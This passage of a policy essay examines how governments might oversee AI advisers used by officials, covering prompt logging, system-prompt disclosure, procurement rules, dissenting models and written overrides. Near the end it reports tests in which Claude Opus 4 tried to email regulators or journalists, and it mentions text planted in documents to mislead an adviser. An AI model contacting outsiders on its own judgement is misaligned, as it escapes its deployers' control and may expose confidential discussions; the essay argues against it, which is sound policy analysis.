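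The U.S. Army's guidance (2025) was stricter, covering all user interactions with AI systems, including prompts. It warned that people could also use such systems to evade record-keeping rules on a large scale. A logging rule might be hardest to enforce at the White House, where a separate law covers presidential records. American Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Trump administration endangering national security with records law stance* (2026) that former National Archives officials have urged an appeals court to reject the administration's attempts to ignore a requirement to keep those records.

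### Showing the instructions

If the cabinet paper also had to include the system prompt, ministers would see that somebody had told the adviser to treat the timetable as settled. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) argues that leaders and experts should always try to say where their knowledge comes from. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, she put the prompt and the name of the software on the slide. She cautions that a chatbot may not have based its answer on the sources it names, so somebody has to check them.

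Disclosure is a weaker safeguard against retraining, because a department that has trained a model to play down delays can publish a prompt that contains no such instruction. The version number then helps only if an auditor can still run the earlier version and compare the two.

AI companies' own rules offer some protection. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude may keep a system prompt confidential, but should admit it exists if a user asks and should not lie about its contents. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also allows confidential instructions and tells models not to lie to users. But these rules protect the person using the model, who in this case is the deputy and already knows what the prompt says. They don't protect the other ministers, because they never talk to the model.

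Anthropic also lets organisations that deploy Claude switch off some default behaviours, including balanced perspectives on controversial topics. It gives the example of a debate practice app, whose users expect one-sided material. Switching off balance would be much less appropriate in a planning tool for ministers, but Claude usually cannot verify a deployer's stated purpose and has to judge from context.

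American procurement rules focus on what suppliers build into a model. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would protect the kind of caveat that disappeared from the white paper on Iraq. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Neither principle restrains the deputy, a user who changed the prompt after the department had bought the model.

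Suppliers must provide a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also request further information, including system prompts, but need not. They do not have to apply the memo to national security systems, although Vought encourages them to. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

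Two sets of contract language followed in October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its buyers to comply with the principles and gave them templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, dropped most of the wording about "unbiased AI". Its clause asks suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty.

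The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what this meant (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though he considered the final clause much less open to abuse than the drafts. For example, an official who was tired of a model's warnings about mines could complain that it was ideologically opposed to military risk.

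In Britain, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, its data and who supervises it. It does not include the output an official received on a particular occasion, and departments can withhold details on national security grounds.

American intelligence analysts must follow Directive 203 even when they use AI to write a draft. But a policymaker who questions a model directly is not bound by the directive, and may no longer need to ask the analysts.

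### A model told to object

The cabinet could also ask a second model, made by a different company, to make the best case against sailing. If each model misses a given danger 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second model misses half of the dangers that the first one misses, the figure is 10%. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the two models are likely to miss some of the same dangers.

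Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers who work at the US Army's staff college, propose a "Chief Skeptic" in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This AI would be built to disagree with its users. It would reject phrases such as "we feel strongly" and require a numerical probability instead. It would also use a method set out by Richards Heuer of the CIA, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks every piece of evidence against each.

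In the convoy example, suppose the minesweepers have found no mines for six days. The channel may be clear, or a storm may have kept the minesweepers in port. The cabinet should ask for the weather reports to help tell which.

Woolley and McConnell believe their sceptic would have "systematically dismantled" the case on Iraq's weapons by making policymakers consider that Saddam was bluffing. That seems too optimistic, because few analysts thought of that explanation in 2002, and a model trained on expert writing might have missed it too. They report no test of their idea. They also treat leaders mainly as victims of their own biases, but a leader who knows the caveats and wants them removed, as in Rovner's account, won't switch the sceptic on.

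A model told to object will object whether or not the plan is dangerous, so ministers learn little from the fact that it objected and have to judge its argument. The Energy Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes carried weight because its centrifuge experts believed what they wrote. For the most serious decisions, a small human team should therefore argue against the plan as well. The team can also telephone people with direct knowledge, such as the commander of the minesweepers, whereas the model may have only the documents that somebody chose to give it.

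### Who runs the adviser

None of these rules will work if the deputy controls the log, writes the prompt and chooses the second model. Someone outside his chain of command should run the system. The deputy could then ask whatever he liked but could not change the instructions, and the minister could not dismiss the operator over the answers.

In the United States, inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, could run the AI advisers, but a president can dismiss them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in a single night in January 2025. An office that answers to Congress would be harder to purge, although presidents would probably object to congressional staff running their advisers. A single operator for the whole government would also be risky, because anyone who gained control of it could change the advice everywhere.

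Internal oversight can easily lapse, as it did at the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's "Responsible AI" programme in report GAO-27-107837, dated 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives the report's main finding as the failure of the programme's coordinating council to meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped them address.

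The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. The office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the programme's plan were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

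According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon had also moved its chief AI office down a level in August 2025, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 then redefined responsible AI to include using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses.

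GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases no requirements matched the department's own principles, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. A Marine Corps respondent said the programme's tools were not available on classified systems, where planners would presumably discuss something like the convoy. Ten cases are too few to describe the whole department, which reported 378 AI uses.

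None of this is evidence that anyone suppressed a warning. Party politics is also a poor explanation for the lapse, since the council stopped meeting under Biden and resumed under Trump. But a council that didn't meet for more than half a year would have been very unlikely to notice if a deputy had changed a system prompt.

A 2025 White House memo gives civilian agencies other duties. They must appoint a chief AI officer, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). An AI that only gives advice may not count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants unlikely to need the extra scrutiny that high-impact uses get. That opinion covers only hiring, but an official could apply the same reasoning to a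 tool that merely supports his own judgement.

### Overruling in writing

The simplest rule applies to the human. If the deputy wants to go ahead despite a serious warning from the adviser, he should quote the warning in the cabinet paper, give his reason for rejecting it and sign his name. He might write, "The port has food for nine days, and I accept the risk to the ships." That would be a proper decision, and the cabinet could disagree with it.

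Britain already does something similar for public spending. If the most senior official in a department believes that a proposal is unworkable or poor value for money, they can ask the minister for a written direction to proceed, which the department normally publishes. An AI adviser cannot be relied on to insist on a signature, so the operator would have to ask for one. Neither the American procurement memo nor the National Archives' guidance requires anything like this.

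Deciding what counts as serious is difficult. If the adviser attaches a grave warning to 40 of 50 proposals, officials will soon paste the same reason into every form. If the threshold is high, the deputy will argue that a week's delay in clearing mines falls below it. AI companies have the same argument over their safety thresholds. The operator could reduce the difficulty by setting the threshold in advance, for example at a 10% chance of losing a ship, and by ruling on doubtful cases instead of leaving them to the deputy.

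### Should an adviser tell someone else?

Suppose that none of these rules exists, and that the AI adviser can send email. Should it tell the cabinet about the eight warnings?

The AI may be the only witness to what the deputy did. A human adviser would deserve some blame for saying nothing when the cabinet was about to risk three crews on misleading advice.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists in tests where it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly.

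The case against letting AI advisers report suppression to outsiders rests partly on how many reports would be mistaken. Suppose officials have a million conversations with AI advisers, and 100 of them involve real suppression. A model that reports 90% of these and wrongly reports only one in a thousand of the others will send 90 justified reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so only about 8% of its reports will be right. If each report goes to a journalist or a foreign ally, the mistakes will expose about 1,000 confidential discussions.

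The model also has very little context. The deputy may have told the cabinet about the mines in person, or the navy may have sent better information that morning. An enemy could plant forged documents to provoke a report. Officials who know an adviser may inform on them will also stop asking it difficult questions, which is a form of non-commissioning.

A deeper objection is that if developers train models to act against the people who deploy them whenever the models judge it right, those people will find it much harder to correct a model with bad judgement. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic states that Claude's absolute prohibitions limit its own actions and do not direct it to prevent harm by others, and accepts that this will sometimes have bad results. Anthropic also tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good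 enough.

Human officials could instead decide in advance what gets reported and to whom. The operator's software could compare each cabinet paper with the log and alert a security-cleared reviewer if a serious warning was missing. The model would then not have to decide whom to trust. With the same error rates, the reviewer would get about 1,090 alerts, which would take about 270 hours to check at 15 minutes each. Any mistakes would stay inside the government.

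That seems clearly better than letting a model choose its own audience, at least at current error rates. It still fails if the reviewer works for the person under review, as the ombudsman did in Tulsi Gabbard's office. In that case, the most an AI adviser can properly do is repeat the warning to the deputy and refuse to write a paper that hides it.

### Secrecy, error and the right to decide

Officials could reasonably object that a complete log would help an enemy spy, because it would contain the convoy's route, its date and every weakness anyone had asked about. The department should therefore keep the log as secret as the plan, give the cabinet the count and the warnings, and publish nothing until the ships are safe. The US Federal Reserve similarly delays the release of its staff's forecasts. The need for secrecy justifies restricting who reads the log, but not deleting it or withholding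 it from ministers cleared to see the plan.

The adviser may also be wrong. It could misread a report from the minesweepers, or an enemy could plant text in the documents it searches so that it warns against a safe route. A model's advice might also be slanted for reasons its developers don't understand. The rules would give these errors more influence than they have now, because an official may follow a bad warning rather than overrule it in writing and look reckless if anything goes wrong. But if the adviser confused two channels and the navy has confirmed that the chosen one is clear, the official can give that as a strong written reason for overruling the warning. The log would also help investigators find any planted text afterwards.

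The last objection is that voters elected the minister, not the adviser or its operator. The rules are consistent with this as long as only the elected government can stop the convoy. They would become a veto in practice if the port ran out of food before the paperwork was done, so in an emergency the deputy should be able to act first and file his reasons within a day or two.

AI may also make it more necessary to record the reasons for decisions. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. A president who needs fewer officials to analyse and carry out a plan also has fewer people who might object, resign or keep a copy of it.
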